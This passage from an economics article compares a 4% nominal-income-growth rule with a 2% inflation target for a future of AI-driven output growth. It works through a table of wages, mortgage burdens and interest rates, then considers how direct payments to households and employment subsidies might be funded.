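Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin, told elsiejang1 that letting prices fall would share the gains from AI more simply than taxing them would, because everyone who buys things would benefit automatically. The post raises two objections. One company might dominate AI and keep its prices high, so the savings never reach customers. And people who have lost their incomes can't buy things however cheap they are.

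### Three policies compared

Beckworth proposes a policy for a milder future in which AI raises output growth to 6% a year. As elsiejang1 describes it, the central bank would keep total income growing 4% a year, and prices would fall by about 2% a year. Beckworth fears that holding inflation at 2% would require so much new money that it could cause asset bubbles and mislead investors. Elsiejang1 adds that wages and debt payments would remain sustainable because incomes would still be rising.

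The table shows a test of this over 12 years in which output doubles. The worker again starts with a $60,000 wage and pays $15,000 a year on an old mortgage.

| | Beckworth's 4% income growth | 2% inflation target |
|---|---|---|
| Total income after 12 years | +60% | +155% |
| Price level after 12 years | −20% | +27% |
| Wage if the labour share stays at 60% | $96,000 | $153,000 |
| Wage if the labour share falls to 30% | $48,000 | $77,000 |
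| Mortgage payment as a share of the lower wage | 31% | 20% |
| Nominal interest rate if the safe real rate is 7% | 5% | 9% |
| Nominal interest rate if the safe real rate is 0% | Stuck near 0% (should be −2%) | 2% |

If the labour share holds, the proposal works well. Dollar wages rise by more than half, and old mortgages become easier to pay. If the labour share drops, the proposal also does less damage than keeping total income constant, because dollar wages fall only if the share goes below about 37% by the end of the 12 years. But if the share halves, dollar wages fall 20% and the mortgage takes 31% of pay instead of 25%.

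The last two rows matter more for hoarding. If fast growth raises real rates as Chow and colleagues expect, a central bank following Beckworth's rule could normally cut rates by 5 points. If Maresca is right about safe rates, it could not cut them at all, and cash would be a better investment than a safe loan. The 2% target works in both cases, but it requires total income to grow about 8% a year, and in the first case the central bank would have to set an interest rate of around 9% and stick to it.

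A government could combine direct payments to households with either policy. In a June 2026 post on X, Elon Musk called for the Treasury to "send money directly to the people", but the Miami Herald pointed out that he gave no amount or funding plan.

Newly created money could prevent deflation, but it could pay for only a small income. Suppose total income is $100,000 per household and people spend each dollar five times a year, so there is $20,000 of money per household. Raising total income by 4% takes about $800 of new money per household, and 8% takes $1,600. Even if output grew 30% a year, 2% inflation would require only about $6,500 per household in the first year. If the Treasury created much more than that and people spent it, prices would rise faster than 2%. The Treasury could safely create more if people left the money idle, which is also when a central bank most needs its help.

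Payments large enough to live on would therefore have to come mostly from taxes or borrowing, but the sums could be manageable. In the mortgage example where prices halve, the worker needs $37,500 instead of $30,000 to be as well off as before. The $7,500 difference is 7.5% of total income, and the owner could pay it and still afford more than three times as much as before automation.

Like Musk's payments, Fornaro and Wolf's employment subsidy would cost owners money. The subsidy encourages firms to keep people at work, whereas Musk's payments would also reach people no firm wants to hire. If machines can do nearly everything, more people will be in that position and fewer jobs will be worth subsidising.
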